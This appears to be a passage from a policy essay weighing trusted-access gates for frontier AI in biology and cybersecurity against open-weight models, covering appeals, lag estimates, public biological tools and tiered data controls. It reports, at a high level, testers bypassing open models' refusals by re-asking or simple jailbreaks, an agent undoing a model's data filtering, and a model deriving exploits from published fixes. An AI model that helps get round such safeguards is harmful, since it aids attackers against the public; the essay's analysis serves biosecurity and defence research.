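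National schemes could spare researchers from applying to each company separately. In the United States, for example, an AI company could accept approvals from the Federal Select Agent Program. In many countries, researchers refused by a public body can also challenge the decision in court. But governments take nationality into account. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, exempts citizens of certain friendly countries. A worldwide network of such schemes would probably give easier access to researchers from allied countries, and it would not help scientists in countries without a scheme.

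An independent review board could hear appeals, much as hospital ethics committees judge research proposals. If 20,000 people applied to a programme each year and 5% of them appealed, the board would have 1,000 cases a year. With three reviewers spending two hours each on a case, the work would take 6,000 hours, or between three and four full-time jobs, which AI companies could easily pay for jointly. Secrecy would be a bigger problem, because a company may have rejected someone based on intelligence it can't share, and board members would read unpublished research plans. Reviewers with security clearances could see more of the evidence, but they would mostly come from one country.

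Publishing the criteria takes less work, and Anthropic's cyber programme shows that it is practical. Publication does little harm if the evidence is hard to fake, because knowing that a firm needs CREST accreditation doesn't make it easier for an attacker to get. Criteria that depend on secrecy, such as the patterns that make a reviewer suspicious, should stay private. Reviewers could still tell rejected applicants which requirement they failed and whether it would be worth applying again.

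A company that is unsure about an applicant can also grant partial access. BioTIER's labels for individual pathogens would let the company approve a researcher for questions about one plant virus and keep everything else blocked. If the applicant turned out to be dishonest, the damage would be limited to that subject. Someone with a modest record could start with this limited access and ask for more after a year of ordinary use. By then the company would have better evidence about them than an employer's letter.

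## What can a gate do about models anyone can download?

Trusted-access programmes and safety classifiers run on a company's servers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can run it on their own machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 as examples of these open-weight models.

Someone who runs a model at home has no account to verify and sends no text to anyone who could scan it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, notes that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access. A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but users can often train them away. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals of hacking tasks just by asking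 again. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, and got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

Open models also suit honest users who want privacy, since nobody has to see their passport or their clients' weaknesses.

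A gate is therefore useful only while the gated model can do something that downloadable models can't. The same is true of monitoring.

### How long is the lead?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate. It measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a combined index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

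The research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag for downloadable models since January at four months. The newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) objects that this estimate defines catching up generously, so the real lag may be longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks the models can handle.

In cybersecurity, closed models' lead looks somewhat longer. AISI found in July that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

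| Subject | Open model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (Raschka) |
| General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average (Epoch AI) |
| Length of tasks | Several | 4.4 months (Mozilla) |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months (Barry) |
| Biology | GLM-5.2 | "A few months", without a precise measurement |

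A model can be only slightly behind in general ability but far behind at hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out in July. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when the model was asked to write exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, none of its exploits could run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41. The testers, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so those results roughly represent what a gated tier would offer. Kimi K3 still completed a simulated attack on a poorly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

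It is less clear how far GLM-5.3 trails Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues describe it as similarly capable, which would mean that Anthropic's lead lasted less than five months, from April to late August. If Barry's gap of six to seven months is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model only matches closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to emphasise the danger of a rival's unguarded model, though admitting that it has lost its lead also reflects badly on Anthropic.

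The evidence is weakest for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other subjects.

### Biological tools that are already public

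Chatbots are only part of the problem in biology, because scientists have been publishing specialised design tools for years. RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, made the most detailed survey, described in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). They found 1,131 tools through a literature search, expert suggestions and a further targeted search. They judged that 367 might be among the most advanced, then picked 57 to cover eight categories, such as protein engineering and predicting the properties of pathogens. They rated each of the 57 on its potential for misuse, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

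RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools at the highest level of concern and 15 at the next level. A review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, gives the initial total as 1,107 and reports that 61.5% of the most worrying tools were fully open source. That is eight of 13, so reclassifying one tool would move the figure by about eight percentage points. If the method gave tools a higher score for being easy to obtain, that would also have pushed open tools into the top group.

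The survey found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's capabilities were and how easy the tool was to get. This finding matters more than the 61.5% because it suggests developers of dangerous tools were no more careful about releasing them than other developers were.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that only about 23% of the biological models it covers have open weights, but 58% come with open code for running them and 46% with their training data. Zakaria notes that many biological tools need only modest computing power, so someone who has the code and data may be able to train a copy without the weights.

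Neither survey shows what the tools can do in practice. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* notes that a catalogue can record a model's size and whether its weights are public, but that few researchers have published direct measurements of dangerous abilities. The managed access that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) proposes could still apply to the next generation of tools, but nobody can take back the eight that are already open.

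### Restricting the data instead

If developers around the world can train a tool cheaply, controlling the training data may be easier than controlling the tool. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort biological data by how much a model could learn from it about dangerous viruses. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the five levels and suggests controls for each.

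| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open to anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited identity, with hardware keys |
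| 3 | What makes viruses that probably infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for a particular use, inside a secure computing environment |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, inside a secure environment with the strictest checks |

The rules would cover only newly created data. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, explains that this could be enough because scientists have yet to generate most of the data future models will need, and because trying to withdraw data that is already public would probably fail.

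Privacy research has long let approved scientists study records they may not take away. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) names two of the precedents in the *Science* article, the US health study All of Us and England's OpenSAFELY. In a trusted research environment such as OpenSAFELY, researchers send their code to the data, and only results that pass a check can leave. The same arrangement could let a virologist train a model on restricted data without keeping a copy of the data or, at the highest levels, the model's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has run such an environment for large-scale AI training.

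Identity checks can also control who downloads the data used to train a model. This protects privacy better than a gated chatbot does, because the data's host can watch for unusual downloads without reading anyone's questions.

### Does withholding data work?

Two biological models provide the main evidence. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. The training data for Evo 2, a similar model for DNA, excluded viruses that infect organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

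Researchers then restored some of the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on the sequences of 110 viruses that infect humans, which made it better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Chan and colleagues call the restored ability modest and conclude that filtering data is not enough to keep a model safe. In another experiment, a person without specialist training used an AI coding agent to undo Evo 2's data exclusion in a weekend. However, GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* judges the risk of misuse to be low because other public models already outperform it.

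These results weaken the case for filtering the training data and then publishing the weights. They are more encouraging for Biosecurity Data Levels, because the retraining relied on data that anyone could download. If the necessary data were kept in a secure environment, the same attacker would have nothing to train on. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls could therefore make it safer to release models openly.

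That argument assumes that models need data from laboratory experiments on what mutations do, and can't get far with only the genetic sequences in public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues say this assumption needs more testing, since several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. Another difficulty is that general models may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from published papers and open software, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns. The industry body also expects that these models could help users restore knowledge a developer had filtered out.

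Data controls also face serious practical objections. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers what would have happened in early 2020, when researchers everywhere needed viral data immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone first has to decide that the outbreak is significant, and the earliest days may matter most. Data also crosses borders easily, so the scheme needs every country with major biology laboratories to take part. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls after a 2025 conference, but Yassif, who signed their statement, describes it as a call for many kinds of safeguard, so the signatures don't show support for these five levels in particular.

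Proprietary models may keep their lead over open models longer in biology than in cybersecurity, because biological data is scarce. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that gaps in data will widen the difference between open and proprietary models.

### Buying time, or burdening the honest

Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI likewise describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that even Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

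Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Suppose each fix takes 90 days to reach users, and attackers can find the same flaws as soon as they can download a model comparable to the one defenders use. If attackers get that model 150 days after defenders do, fixes arrive in time for flaws found in the first 60 days. If they get it after 93 days, the current general lag, fixes arrive in time only for flaws found in the first three days. A modestly shorter lag can therefore remove nearly all of the benefit.

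Publishing a fix can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used about $1,000 of computing to work out attacks on six recent Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Software makers would get more from the lead if they shortened that delay.

The opposing view is that the gate mostly inconveniences people who follow the rules. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that the strongest safeguards provide little practical security if capable open models will answer the same questions. Open models may also cost attackers less. At advertised prices, AISI's long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, though Opus got further.

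A gated model can also lose its lead over open models while people wait for approval. Biologists waited three to five months for Anthropic's programme, roughly as long as open models take to catch up in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out five days before Anthropic announced that organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2. A virologist could have downloaded a model about as capable overall as Fable 5.1, though nobody has shown that it was as good at virology.

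Open models limit both the gate's benefit and the burden it puts on honest researchers, since a researcher whom a company turns away can use an open model instead. That researcher loses a few months of progress, has to pay for hardware or hosting, and may not have an employer's permission to use a foreign model.

If copying closed models speeds up open ones, a gate might also lengthen the closed models' lead, because a capability that only approved users can reach is harder to copy. Anthropic has accused three companies of copying Claude, including Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. How much of Kimi's ability comes from Claude is unknown.

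Evidence from cybersecurity could settle much of this. The case for buying time would be stronger if Glasswing's members had delivered fixes for most of their 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 came out, or if criminals kept trying to steal gated accounts, as Anthropic says some have, since they would have little reason to if a free model were good enough. It would be weaker if investigators traced most AI-assisted attacks to downloaded models, or if the lag shrank to a few weeks.

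A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, about two months after GLM-5.3's release, led Lambert, a prominent writer on open models, to reconsider their risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The wave doesn't settle whether open models have made cyberattacks a greater threat, because defenders disclose flaws too, and Lambert's best guess is that more people are now working to patch the internet.

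In biology, no software update protects people from a new pathogen, so a few months' lead is worth less unless someone uses it to develop vaccines or tighten control of laboratory materials. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND plan with nine measures, which include steps like these and protections for tools and datasets. Two tests would show whether a biology gate is worthwhile: whether open models can match gated ones on the restricted questions and, if not, whether retraining them on public data closes the gap. If open models fail both, the gate withholds something attackers can't easily get elsewhere.
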